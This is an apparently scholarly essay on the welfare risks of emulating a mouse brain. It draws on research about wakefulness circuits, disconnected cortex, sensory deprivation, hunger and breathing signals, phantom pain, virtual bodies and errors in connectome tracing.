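The physiologist Frédéric Bremer began the cat experiments in the 1930s. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022) reviews his work and his successors'. When Bremer cut between the brain and the spinal cord, the cat lost all feeling and movement below the neck, but its brain still alternated between sleeping and waking rhythms. When he cut through the midbrain instead, the forebrain's EEG showed large synchronised waves like those of sleep. Bremer concluded that the brain needs sensory input to stay awake, and that the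 first group of cats had still received enough of it from the head.

Later experiments showed that Bremer had probably misread his result. A cut just in front of the trigeminal nerves, which carry sensation from the face, caused coma, while a cut just behind them did not, which seemed to support him. But when another team angled the cut to separate the trigeminal nerves from the brain while sparing more of the brainstem above them, the cats did not fall into coma. A second cut further forward did cause coma. So staying out of coma depended on a small piece of brainstem tissue and had little to do with sensation from the face. In human patients, injuries that cause coma overlap in much the same region. Researchers still don't know which cells in that region are essential, and no single neuromodulator seems indispensable.

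Grady and colleagues note that some of the cats with midbrain cuts regained waking rhythms and a daily cycle over the following month. Their forebrains still contained the hypothalamus and basal forebrain, and stimulating the basal forebrain could activate the EEG of a comatose cat. An emulation that left out only the brainstem might recover in the same way if its wiring could adapt. Nobody can say whether the cats' isolated forebrains felt anything, since a forebrain cut off from the muscles has almost no way to show it.

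### Isolated cortex in awake children

Children with severe epilepsy that drugs do not control sometimes undergo hemispherotomy. The surgeon severs the diseased hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. The child recovers and is plainly conscious, thanks to the other hemisphere. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined what the disconnected side was doing in ten such children. Seven had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere and three those of its rear portion. The team compared EEGs from the year before surgery with others from 7 to 35 months after it. The children were awake in both, lying on a bed or in a parent's arms. (Bayne, Seth and Massimini are among the co-authors.)

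The main measure was the spectral exponent. EEG power falls as frequency rises, roughly according to P(f) = A × f^β, where P is the power at frequency f, A is a constant, and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter if β is −2 and to an eighth if β is −3. A more negative exponent means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep, under most general anaesthetics and in the vegetative state.

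After surgery, β fell in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the values with those of 44 healthy children and found them typical of N2 and N3, the deeper stages of non-REM sleep. In nine of the ten, β was outside the healthy waking range. Activity in the opposite hemisphere still resembled wakefulness, even though that hemisphere had also lost its connections to the disconnected cortex. The disconnected cortex therefore probably slowed down because it had lost its input from below the cortex, and losing contact with other cortex seems to have mattered much less. Its activity differed somewhat from natural sleep, with smaller and longer waves and no sleep spindles, the short bursts of rhythm that come from the thalamus.

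As evidence on whether sleep-like activity comes with experience, Colombo and colleagues cite three studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep. The sleepers described dreams on 12 to 45% of awakenings, depending on the study, and no experience at all on 22 to 50%. On the rest, they had only a vague sense of having dreamed. In a later survey, the rate of no experience was about 70% in N3 sleep. Slow waves without spindles or fast activity, the pattern in the disconnected cortex, are associated with an even lower chance of dreaming.

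Slow waves don't always indicate unconsciousness. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, are awake and conscious with an EEG full of slow waves. Grady and colleagues describe cats that lost nearly the whole thalamus and were up and moving within one to three days, although a normal waking EEG took ten days to return. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small patch of wakeful cortex. The diseased hemispheres already had slightly slow activity before the operation, so disconnection may not explain all of the slowing seen afterward.

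Earlier brain scans had given more reason to think the isolated hemisphere might be conscious. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children and found patterns in the isolated hemisphere that resembled those of minimally conscious patients. A larger study later found that the hemisphere's main networks were intact, including one active in daydreaming, and its researchers raised the possibility of an island of awareness. But the same networks can persist in coma and under anaesthesia, so their presence is weak evidence of consciousness. The EEG results make it unlikely that the isolated cortex feels anything, but they don't come close to ruling it out.

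### Dreams, anaesthesia and ketamine

A brain that has lost touch with the world can still have experiences if the arousal systems keep the cortex active. In REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the brain shuts out most sensation and blocks movement, while acetylcholine, one of the waking neuromodulators, returns to high levels. *Decoding the circuitry of consciousness* uses lucid dreaming as an example of awareness without wakefulness, and the unresponsive wakefulness state that can follow brain injury as an example of wakefulness without detectable awareness. An emulation might therefore have experiences, such as dreams, without being awake in the ordinary sense.

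A person on ketamine is the closest parallel to a brain without a body. According to Bayne and colleagues, certain doses block signals from inside and outside the body so thoroughly that surgeons can operate. The patient is unresponsive but may be having vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. People given other drugs are also often conscious while unresponsive. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021), researchers gave 39 men one of two anaesthetics and studied another 37 during sleep, then woke them abruptly and asked what they had experienced. Most of the unresponsive men had been having experiences that their own brains generated.

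All these reports come from people, but mice seem to share the physiology. In humans, a magnetic pulse to the cortex sets off a complicated, widespread response during waking, REM sleep and ketamine anaesthesia, and a simple one in deep non-REM sleep. *Investigating the Role of Cerebral Cortex in Consciousness* (Mao, 2023) found that a related measure also tracks sleep and waking in rats and mice.

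*Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), a reply to Bayne and colleagues, objects to using complexity measures on isolated tissue because complexity and experience may not always occur together. The objection is fair for an organoid, which has never been able to report anything, but weaker for dreams and ketamine, because the person wakes up and describes what happened.

All of these states are temporary. In Guillain-Barré syndrome the sleep-wake cycle breaks down as the condition persists, and Bayne and colleagues allow that a brain might need outside input to stay conscious in the long term. If so, losing consciousness would protect an emulation that ran without input for months from further suffering, but not one that ran for only an afternoon.

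### What theories of consciousness predict

Externalists think the physical basis of consciousness extends beyond the brain to include the loop in which an animal's movements change what it senses and its senses guide how it moves. If they are right, a disembodied emulation feels nothing, and connecting it to a virtual body to help it might make it able to suffer for the first time. Dreams are a problem for this view because dreamers have experiences while largely cut off from the loop. An externalist can answer that a dreamer's brain learned to produce experiences during years of contact with the world. But this answer would also allow a disembodied emulation of an adult mouse to have experiences, since it would inherit the results of the mouse's learning.

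Most theories of consciousness are internalist: they hold that the brain is sufficient for consciousness and that the body is only one of the influences on brain activity. These theories all allow for "islands of awareness", which are conscious brains with no input or output, but they disagree about the conditions required. Global workspace theory requires activity that ignites suddenly across frontal and parietal circuits or their equivalents. This would be hard to sustain in a cortex that keeps falling silent, but might be possible in one that is dreaming. Higher-order theories require a brain to represent its own mental states, and it is doubtful that a mouse could do this with or without a body.

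*Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) presents the results from magnetic pulses as a confirmed prediction of integrated information theory. The theory implies that an isolated mouse brain with rich internal activity would be conscious, but that its emulation on ordinary processors would have too little Φ to be conscious. It therefore does not support the claim that disconnection is harmless, since its reason for denying that the emulation is conscious is the hardware.

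A theory of consciousness that stresses action need not require a body. Merker (2007) places the core of consciousness in an upper-brainstem system that combines an animal's motivations, its current target and its choice of what to do next, while the cortex elaborates the contents. On this view, a whole-brain emulation would have that core even if it had no targets and no limbs to move, whereas an emulation of the cortex alone would lack it.

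### What it would take for an emulation to be awake

Suppose engineers emulate only the cortex of a mouse. Sanchez-Vives, Manasanch and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states*, call the slow oscillation the default activity of the cortex, because it appears in deep sleep, in tissue around brain injuries and even in slices of cortex in a dish. To produce it, neurons only need to excite one another and to adapt, so that each spike makes the next one harder to fire. Activity spreads until adaptation silences the neurons together, then starts again as they recover. A faithful emulation of the cortex with no input would probably settle into this rhythm. Under Sandberg's principle, it should then be compared to a deeply anaesthetised mouse, which raises much less concern than a conscious one.

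But a small change to the model could end the slow rhythm. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (Goldman, Kusch and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of 68 regions of human cortex, connected according to brain scans and driven by random noise. One parameter, b, set how strongly the excitatory neurons adapted. At 60 picoamperes, the regions produced synchronised waves of a few cycles per second, as in deep sleep. At zero, they produced irregular activity with a peak near 10 cycles per second, as in resting wakefulness, and responded to stimulation in a more complex way. The simulation has no brainstem. Lowering b imitates the effect of acetylcholine, which reduces adaptation in living neurons. This model raises no welfare concern because each region was an average over many cells, but the same change could shift a much more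 detailed model into a waking state.

Engineers could make that change unintentionally. If they tune the model to recordings from waking mice, the tuning will favour values that keep the cortex in a waking state. The parameters would then reproduce the brainstem's steady influence even though the model had no brainstem. A model without arousal systems is therefore not necessarily asleep.

Whether an isolated cortex could be conscious depends on how the arousal systems contribute to consciousness. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The arousal systems may be a cause that something else could replace, as a cigarette can start a forest fire in place of lightning. Or their activity may be part of consciousness itself, in which case no isolated cortex could be conscious. Mao's experiments support the first possibility. Stimulating cortical neurons directly with light could rouse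 rodents, or at least activate their cortex, from sleep, anaesthesia and a coma induced through the brainstem. Work on cultured neurons also supports it. *In vitro Cortical Network Firing is Homeostatically Regulated* (2018) describes cultures that left their slow rhythm when given a mixture of waking neuromodulators and returned to it afterwards. However, Mao's animals still had the rest of their brains, and a waking pattern in cultured neurons does not prove that they have experiences.

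A whole emulated brain with working arousal systems and no senses would be more worrying in nearly every respect. It would resemble the dreamers and ketamine patients, who do report experiences, much more than the children's disconnected cortex. It could be conscious whichever way the arousal systems matter, and on Merker's theory as well as most internalist ones. It would also contain the deeper structures that take part in pain and fear. The arousal systems affect more than the rhythm of the cortex. *Activating an anterior nucleus gigantocellularis subpopulation triggers emergence from pharmacologically-induced coma* (2019) reports that in mice comatose from low blood sugar, stimulating one group of brainstem neurons for a few seconds produced movement and made the animals responsive to painful stimuli.

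Such an emulation could include every neuron and still not wake up. If the model left out neuromodulators, the arousal neurons could fire normally without changing the cortex. *The Cortical States of Wakefulness* attributes the end of slow fluctuations in a mouse's whisker cortex during active waking to acetylcholine. When experimenters blocked acetylcholine receptors there and also silenced the thalamus, the cortex no longer shifted to the active waking state. To emulate an awake mouse, builders would need to model the effects of its neuromodulators and give its cortex steady input from the thalamus or a substitute. If they wanted to avoid creating an awake mouse, they could leave out both and then check that the cortex stayed in slow waves.

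### Evidence that would change the verdict

There would be less reason to treat an emulated cortex as probably unconscious if electrodes inside a disconnected hemisphere detected patches of waking activity that the scalp EEG had missed. Researchers could also test these hemispheres for complex responses to magnetic pulses, although stimulating epileptic tissue could cause seizures. If doctors supplied the missing input artificially and the hemisphere then responded like a waking brain, an emulated cortex with waking settings would deserve much the same caution as a whole brain. If the hemisphere stayed in slow waves whatever they tried, that would support the view that the arousal systems are part of consciousness itself.

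The most informative experiment on a whole brain would be to repeat the BrainEx study at body temperature, without the drug that quiets the neurons. If the pig's brain fell into lasting slow waves as soon as it lost its senses, while its brainstem was still healthy, that would be good evidence that a disembodied emulation would do the same. Organised waking activity would considerably strengthen the concern that such an emulation might be conscious. Researchers would have to treat the pig's brain as possibly conscious during the experiment.

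## What the absence of a body could feel like

Suppose an emulated mouse without a body is awake. What it feels would then depend largely on what the engineers supply in place of the signals a living body sends. They have four options:

- no input, so that every sensory nerve stays silent;
- random input, so that the nerves carry meaningless noise;
- a crude virtual body, with some senses working and others missing;
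- a virtual body whose signals reach the wrong neurons, or reach the right ones at the wrong strength.

No animal has survived losing every signal from its body, so the evidence comes from people and animals that lost only some of those signals.

### Why silence is not neutral

A programmer with no data for one of an emulation's inputs will often set it to zero. But many nerves are active all the time, and when they stop firing, the brain responds as if to an emergency rather than to an absence of sensation. Pressure sensors in the large arteries of the neck and chest fire with every heartbeat, and their firing restrains the nerves that speed up the heart and tighten the blood vessels. When an animal bleeds, the sensors fire less, and the brainstem raises the heart rate and triggers the release of stress hormones. An emulated brainstem that received nothing from these sensors would probably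 react as if the animal's blood pressure had collapsed. When surgery or radiation destroys the same nerves in people, they can have surges of blood pressure with headaches, sweating and anxiety.

For pain fibres, by contrast, zero is the right input, because most of them are nearly silent in a healthy animal. Noise would risk causing pain. People with injured nerves often feel burning or stabbing pain because the damaged fibres fire on their own.

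| Signal | In a healthy animal at rest | What silence normally means |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure sensors | Fire with each heartbeat | Blood pressure has collapsed |
| Lung stretch sensors | Fire with each breath | The lungs are not filling |
| Leptin, a hormone from fat | Always in the blood | The fat stores are gone |
| Carbon dioxide sensors | Moderately active | There is no need to breathe |
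| Balance organs | Fire steadily on both sides | The inner ear is damaged |
| Pain fibres | Nearly silent | Nothing is wrong |

A partly simulated sense may be worse for an emulation than a missing one. In monkeys, the nerve fibres from the balance organs fire about 90 times a second while the head is still, and the brain detects a turn from the difference between the two ears. People who suddenly lose one balance organ feel violent spinning and may vomit for days, while those who lose both at once are unsteady but usually have much less vertigo. Engineers who connected an emulated mouse's balance organs one at a time could therefore make it very sick until both were connected.

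No single default value is neutral for every nerve, so each nerve needs its own resting value. Physiologists know this value for some nerves but not for others.

### Hunger in a brain with no stomach

Hunger is the drive with the best evidence. AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, become active when a mouse fasts. The review *Obesity* explains that leptin and insulin continuously inhibit these neurons, and that both hormones fall during a fast. Food in the gut also inhibits them. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, researchers infused glucose, fat or a liquid meal into fasted mice and found that the neurons became less active. Part of this effect depended on a gut hormone called GIP.

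Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, switched these neurons on and off in living mice. The mice avoided having them switched on and came to prefer flavours and places paired with switching them off. Food cues alone quickly reduced the neurons' activity. Betley's team concluded that mice learn what to seek partly because eating and drinking end an unpleasant signal.

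Not everyone agrees that the signal is unpleasant. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen and colleagues stimulated AgRP neurons before giving mice any food. Afterwards, the mice preferred the food that had followed the stimulation and would overeat it, as if the stimulation had made it more rewarding. Both results could be right if AgRP activity is rewarding when food is available and unpleasant when it is not. In that case, the activity would be unpleasant for a mouse without a body, which never has any food.

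Brain slices in a dish, which have also lost their body, hint at what an emulated hypothalamus would do without signals about food. *Diet composition, not calorie intake, rapidly alters intrinsic excitability* reports that AgRP neurons in slices from fasted mice fired 2.7 times a second on average, and 0.24 times a second after the researchers added leptin. These cells therefore kept firing without a body, and slowed when they received a signal that normally comes from it. However, the slices came from animals that were already hungry, and the dose of leptin was far above what circulates in a lean mouse, so the contrast is probably smaller in a living animal.

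Without signals from a body, an emulation would also receive no ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach and intestine that, as *Action of Neurotransmitter* describes, stimulates appetite and acts on AgRP neurons. Losing ghrelin may not offset the loss of the signals that restrain these neurons, because the neurons in the slices still fired without a stomach to supply it.

Mice with the *ob/ob* mutation make no working leptin. Their AgRP neurons are overactive, and they eat until they are obese. People with a similar inherited deficiency are ravenous from infancy, and leptin injections relieve their hunger. These people provide the closest human evidence of how it feels to lack this one signal. *AgRP neuron hyperactivity drives hyperglycemia in a mouse model* reports that turning off the AgRP neurons in *ob/ob* mice returned their blood sugar to normal, but they ate as much as before. Leptin does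 reduce their eating, so turning off these neurons may not be enough to remove the hunger.

The result in an emulation would depend on how the engineers modelled the cells. If the model includes leptin receptors but the simulated blood contains no leptin, the AgRP neurons would probably fire as they do in starvation. If the model leaves out hormones and the engineers tune it to recordings from well-fed mice, the cells' parameters would already include leptin's inhibitory effect, and the neurons would stay quiet. A more realistic emulation could therefore be hungrier than a simpler one. A living mouse in that state eats or dies, but an emulation would do neither, so its hunger could last as long as the simulation runs. Fixing simulated leptin at the level of a well-fed mouse would take one line of code and probably remove much of the problem.

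### Thirst and breathing

Thirst neurons lie near the front of the hypothalamus, some of them in areas without a blood-brain barrier, where they can detect how concentrated the blood is. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* cites evidence that one group of these neurons is necessary and sufficient for drinking, and that stimulating it is unpleasant. The neurons become active when the blood grows too concentrated. A model with no such signal might leave them inactive, so omitting the signal looks safer for thirst than for hunger. But if an engineer instead set the concentration to a constant that was slightly too high, the emulation would have a thirst that drinking couldn't relieve. In people, a rise of one or two per cent is enough to cause thirst.

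Breathing is potentially the worst of the three. The urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide in the blood, and relief comes partly from the stretching of the lungs. Robert Banzett and his colleagues raised carbon dioxide levels in people who were paralysed from the neck down and breathed by ventilator. These people felt starved of air although their breathing muscles could not move, and larger breaths from the ventilator eased the feeling. An emulation without any carbon dioxide signal might feel no urge to breathe. But if engineers gave it a realistic level of carbon dioxide and no lungs, its brainstem would keep sending commands to breathe without receiving any signal that the lungs had filled, a combination that feels like suffocation in living people.

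### Isolation rooms and flotation tanks

The most famous experiments on sensory deprivation took place in the psychologist Donald Hebb's department at McGill University. In 1954 William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott reported paying 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed around the clock, except for meals and the toilet. They wore frosted goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves with cardboard cuffs over their hands. A foam pillow and the hum of an air conditioner masked most sounds. According to The Conversation's *Silicon soul*, most of them quit after two or three days, when they could no longer think coherently and had begun to hallucinate. Of the 14 students the team questioned closely, all saw dots or simple patterns, seven saw isolated objects and three saw whole scenes. In later experiments, which *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous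 environments* reviews, people who went without sight, sound and touch for up to seven days became more suggestible.

*Silicon soul* infers that an uploaded brain would need an artificial body to stay sane. The McGill study is more relevant to an emulation fed with noise than to one that receives no input, because the students still saw diffuse light and heard a hum. *A phenomenology of meditation-induced light experiences* calls this perceptual isolation and distinguishes it from sensory deprivation, in which the input is reduced. In perceptual isolation, the brain gradually filters out the monotonous signal, and the effects can resemble those of having no signal. If so, feeding random noise to an emulated mouse's eyes and ears would do little to protect it from the effects of isolation.

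Yet many people pay to float in the dark. In *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*, 50 people with anxiety and stress-related disorders spent an hour in a pool of warm, very salty water, with little to see or hear. They came out relaxed and serene, which the researchers describe as the polar opposite of what some of the 1950s volunteers reported. Experiments in which people lay in a dark, quiet room for up to 24 hours also found few ill effects. But in *The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST*, Hruby, Wittmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people after hour-long floats, and most had passed through an altered state of consciousness before regaining their sense of time and place.

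The difference is partly due to duration, an hour against several days, and partly to control. *Exploring the acute cardiovascular effects of Floatation-REST* describes an open pool that people could leave whenever they liked, with an intercom to the experimenter and a light they could switch off themselves. Expectations also matter. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put 20 men, one at a time, in an ordinary lit room for four hours, without any sensory deprivation. Half of them first signed an alarming release form and received a panic button, and these men showed more of the symptoms usually attributed to deprivation. The samples are also selective. Fifteen people never turned up for the anxiety study, and *Hypnagogia, psychedelics, and sensory deprivation* excluded anyone with epilepsy, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

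A mouse emulated without a body has no frightening ideas about sensory deprivation, which may make the experience less distressing. But it cannot know that the deprivation will end, and when it tries to move, nothing happens. This is more like being held in a restraint tube, a standard method of stressing laboratory mice, than like floating in a tank.

All these volunteers still received signals from their hearts, lungs and stomachs. Flotation is therefore good evidence that losing outside input for an hour need not be unpleasant, but it is no evidence about losing signals from inside the body, which seems more dangerous.

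### Phantom limbs and lost sight

People who lose part of their sensory input often go on feeling or seeing things. Most amputees still feel the missing limb. Katleho Limakatso and colleagues pooled the available surveys in 2020 and estimated that 64% of amputees have pain in it. When Lotfi Merabet's team blindfolded 13 healthy volunteers for five days, ten had visual hallucinations, most beginning within the first day or so. In the 1990s Robert Teunisse and colleagues studied 60 Dutch patients who had lost much of their sight and saw things that weren't there. Just over a quarter found this distressing, while the rest were indifferent or enjoyed it.

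People may be able to feel limbs they never had. *Digging into CTM's consciousness* (2025) describes a study by Peter Brugger and colleagues of a 44-year-old woman who was born without forearms or legs but felt both. She rated the vividness of these phantom limbs on a seven-point scale, and her ratings were very consistent across sessions. When she moved her phantom hands, a scanner showed activity in the premotor and parietal cortex, which help to plan movements, but not in the primary areas for sensation and movement. Magnetic pulses to her sensorimotor cortex produced feelings in her missing fingers. If a mouse's brain contains a similar model of its body, a bodiless emulation might feel that it has paws and whiskers, and might feel pain in them.

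Whether an emulation without a body would feel phantom pain depends on what causes that pain. One theory is that it comes from changes in the brain, as the area that served the limb loses its input and becomes disorganised. Another is that it comes from the cut nerves, which keep firing. In 2014 Apostol Vaso, Marshall Devor and their colleagues injected local anaesthetic next to the spines of leg amputees to block signals from the severed nerves, and phantom pain faded within minutes in most of them. This supports the nerve theory, and an emulated brain has no cut nerves unless someone simulates them. But some people whose spinal cords are completely severed feel severe pain far below the injury, in parts of the body that can no longer send signals to the brain. An emulation could therefore feel phantom pain, but the risk is probably lower than the 64% rate among amputees suggests.

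Evidence from rodents is harder to interpret. After surgeons cut the nerves to a rat's leg, the rat often gnaws its numb toes. Some researchers take this as a sign of something like phantom limb pain, while others think the rat is treating the numb foot as a foreign object.

### How neurons respond to lost input

Neurons adjust themselves to keep their average activity near a set level. When input falls, they strengthen their remaining excitatory synapses and change their ion channels so that they fire more easily. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cultured rat neurons with a drug for two days and found that the synapses grew stronger. When they raised the neurons' activity instead, the synapses grew weaker.

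A simple model shows why this can go wrong. Let a neuron's firing rate be r = w × x, where x is the rate of its input and w is the strength of its synapses. If the neuron raises w whenever r is below a target r\*, it settles at w = r\*/x. Cutting the input to a tenth therefore makes the synapses ten times as strong, and as x approaches zero, w grows without limit. Real cells stop well before that, but by then they may be amplifying stray activity that previously had little effect. Amplified noise in the visual cortex could be what patients see as patterns and faces, and in a pain pathway it could be felt as pain. The loss of inhibition adds to the effect. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a review, concludes that deprivation can upset the balance between excitation and inhibition in the cortex and the regions below it, and in an extreme case that could lead to seizures.

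The process takes hours or days, whereas the brainstem responds to a fall in blood pressure within seconds. It also requires synapses that can change, which the minimum standard for an emulation does not include. A model with fixed synapses could not become more excitable in this way, but it could still be hungry or short of breath from the first moment.

### Signals connected to the wrong places

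Even a virtual body that sends the brain many signals can send the wrong ones. Eon Systems acknowledges that its engineers set the strength of the fly's touch and taste signals by hand, as they did with its turning. Part of the problem is that the brain and body came from different animals. Andregg told M2now's *Flies In The Machine* that the company could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body of the fly that supplied the brain, and that it plans to scan brain and body together.

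In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry created a wiring error of this kind in rats. He crossed the sensory nerves of their hind legs, so that signals from the right foot arrived where signals from the left foot should have. When he shocked the right foot, the rat pulled up the left one. Rats with a sore on one foot limped as if the other were hurt, and they never learned to correct these responses. An emulated mouse with two nerves swapped might feel pain in a paw that nothing was touching, and withdrawing that paw would not relieve the pain.

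Normal behaviour would not show that an emulated brain was correctly connected to its body. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) explain that their worm connectome could make a fly's body walk because an artificial neural network had learned to turn its signals into leg movements. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggested to The Transmitter that any random network connected in this way might make the virtual fly walk. An emulated mouse could likewise trot around its cage while its brain received meaningless signals, because a trained controller would still produce normal movements.

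### What a mouse would miss, and what a monkey would

A body good enough for a mouse would not suit a monkey. A mouse can make out only about half a cycle of stripes per degree of view, which a camera could match with one pixel per degree, whereas a macaque sees detail dozens of times finer. The mouse depends much more on smell and on its whiskers, which it sweeps back and forth several times a second, so getting those senses right would matter more than giving it good eyes.

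Both species also need company, though monkeys probably suffer more without it. At the University of Wisconsin in the 1960s, Harry Harlow and his colleagues raised rhesus monkeys from birth alone in steel chambers for three, six or twelve months. When the monkeys came out, many clutched themselves and rocked. One of the six that had spent three months alone refused to eat and died five days later. The other three-month monkeys recovered quite well, but those isolated for six months played very little with others, and those isolated for a year hardly interacted at all. The chambers were lit and the monkeys had enough food, so they mainly lacked contact with other monkeys.

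The experiments used tiny groups of infants that had never learned normal monkey behaviour, whereas an emulation of an adult would inherit the effects of a normal upbringing. A survey that Corrine Lutz and colleagues published in 2003 is more relevant to adults. Of 362 rhesus monkeys living in individual cages, 321 showed at least one abnormal behaviour, most often pacing, and some wounded themselves. Most of those monkeys could see and hear others nearby, which a solitary emulation could not.

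Mice tolerate solitude better, but they still do poorly alone. Moriel Zelikowsky and colleagues found in 2018 that two weeks of isolation made male mice more aggressive and left them frightened for longer after a threat. Adding a companion doesn't reliably solve the problem, because unfamiliar male mice often fight.

A companion could be another emulation, which would add a second animal that might suffer, or a scripted puppet, which may not be convincing. Harlow's earlier work suggests that a puppet could give some comfort, since infant monkeys spent most of the day clinging to a cloth-covered dummy, even when a bare wire dummy held the milk. But monkeys that grew up with only a cloth dummy still behaved very abnormally with other monkeys. A warm, mouse-scented object might be enough for a mouse during a short run, but I would not expect a monkey to accept a puppet for long.

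A monkey would also need things to do. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, an account of a talk by Sandberg, suggests that virtual worlds like the online game Second Life might be too boring for the minds inside them.

### How much body is enough

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two views of how closely an emulation's body must match the original, without choosing between them. On the first, the body must be reproduced in considerable detail. The brain and spinal cord tune movements to particular limbs, with their own lengths, weights and muscles, so a generic body might make learned skills useless. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also constantly shape temperament and drives. On the second view, a generic body is enough. People who lose limbs or organs, or receive cochlear implants, keep their memories and personality. The brain's orderly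 maps of the senses and muscles also give engineers obvious places to connect a substitute. On this view, a body is adequate if it lets the emulation act and sense the results, and if the emulation can adapt to it.

Most of this dispute is about whether the emulation would remain the same individual. The case for a generic body depends on treating passing physiological states, such as moods and the effects of hormones, as less important than lasting memories and traits. That may be right for identity, but it can't be right for welfare, because hunger, pain and fear are passing states. A mouse could be comfortable or in agony whether or not it kept the skills it had learned.

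Existing virtual bodies do not help here, because researchers built them to study movement. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) presents a virtual rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom. It has sensors in its joints and tendons, touch sensors in its paws, a sense of balance and acceleration, and a head camera of 64 by 64 pixels, but no internal organs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, calls for more precise bones, joints and muscles based on body scans, better simulated eyes, and receptors that sense limb position. These would make a virtual mouse run more naturally, but without signals from internal organs, the emulated brain could still feel starved.

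For welfare, the better test is whether each simulated organ responds as quickly as the brain expects. Leptin levels change over hours, so a constant level would be realistic for a short run. Breathing needs a working loop, in which a command from the brainstem inflates a simulated lung within a fraction of a second, the stretch sensors fire and carbon dioxide falls. Blood pressure also needs a loop, because when the brain speeds up the heart, it expects the pressure to rise. Neither loop requires an anatomically exact lung or heart. A few equations might be enough, and physiologists have been writing such equations for decades. A simulated body designed for welfare may therefore be easier to build than one designed for biomechanics, though nobody has tested such a simple body on an emulated brain.

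### Whether the brain would adapt

Defenders of a crude body can point out that brains are good at adapting. A cochlear implant replaces about 3,500 sensory cells with some two dozen electrodes. Speech sounds harsh and strange through it at first, yet most adults who lost their hearing late in life learn to follow a conversation within months. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton spent eight days wearing lenses that turned his view of the world upside down. He felt ill at first, but by the end he could get about quite easily. Even the arterial pressure sensors are dispensable in the long run. When Allen Cowley and colleagues disconnected them in dogs, the animals' blood pressure swung wildly, but its daily average was only slightly above normal.

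How well a brain adapts depends on its age. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that destroying the AgRP neurons of newborn mice has little effect on how they eat, while adult mice that lose the same neurons stop eating and starve. Only the newborn brain finds another way to control feeding. Engineers will probably scan adult brains, which may adapt poorly to the absence of a body. Sperry's rats never adjusted to their crossed nerves, and phantom pain can last for decades.

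An emulation can adapt only if its builders give it the means to do so. Zanichelli and colleagues attach this condition to the case for a generic body, but their estimates of the computing power an emulation needs leave out long-term changes in synapses. Without those changes, an emulation would form no new memories and could not get used to anything. Adding plasticity would let it adjust to a crude body, but would also let its neurons become more excitable if the body sent too little input.

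Where adaptation works, the animal suffers before it recovers. Someone who loses a balance organ feels terrible for a few days and then improves. If engineers repeatedly run an emulated mouse with the same defect for an hour and restart it from the original file, each run repeats the first hour of suffering and ends before the mouse can adapt.

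## Scanning errors, wrong parameters and pathological brain activity

An emulated mouse with a perfect virtual body could still suffer if engineers had copied its brain badly. Software can make mistakes when it traces the neurons, and modellers can choose wrong values for the many parameters that a scan doesn't supply. Researchers have measured tracing mistakes in real mouse tissue. Nobody knows how such mistakes would affect a whole emulated mouse, so the evidence comes from simple mathematics and from people and rodents whose brains malfunction in similar ways.

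### Mistakes in the wiring map

Tracing software makes two main kinds of mistake. A split error cuts one neuron into separate pieces, and a merge error joins two neurons into one. According to MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality*, a guide to a large map of mouse cortex, splits remove real connections while merges add false ones. Both happen mostly in axons, the thin fibres that carry a neuron's output. Dendrites, the branches that receive input, are thicker and easier to follow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* that a mistake carries over into every circuit the neuron belongs to, so it can matter far from where it occurs.

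The MICrONS map covers about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) report that software found 524 million synapses in this tissue. They checked the software against 8,611 synapses that people had identified by hand in 70 small samples. About 96% of the software's detections were real, and it found 89% of the real synapses. If those rates hold throughout the tissue, the map contains about 21 million false synapses and is missing about 62 million real ones. In a smaller test, the software assigned 98% of synapses to the right pair of cells.

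The first automatic tracing also fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects. An emulation built directly from it would have had thousands of neurons with two or more cell bodies. People and error-finding programs have since separated almost all of the fused neurons, but correcting the axons is much slower. By September 2024 the map had received more than a million edits, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, some still incomplete. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. At that pace, the axons of a mouse's 70 million neurons would take nearly 300,000 person-years even if each needed only 100 edits.

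Better software has greatly reduced that figure. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, report that Google Research cut its program's errors in tracing mouse axons by 4.4% by training it partly on artificial neuron shapes. They equate this to saving 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain. If the work falls in proportion to the errors, proofreading the whole brain would still take about 3,400 person-years.

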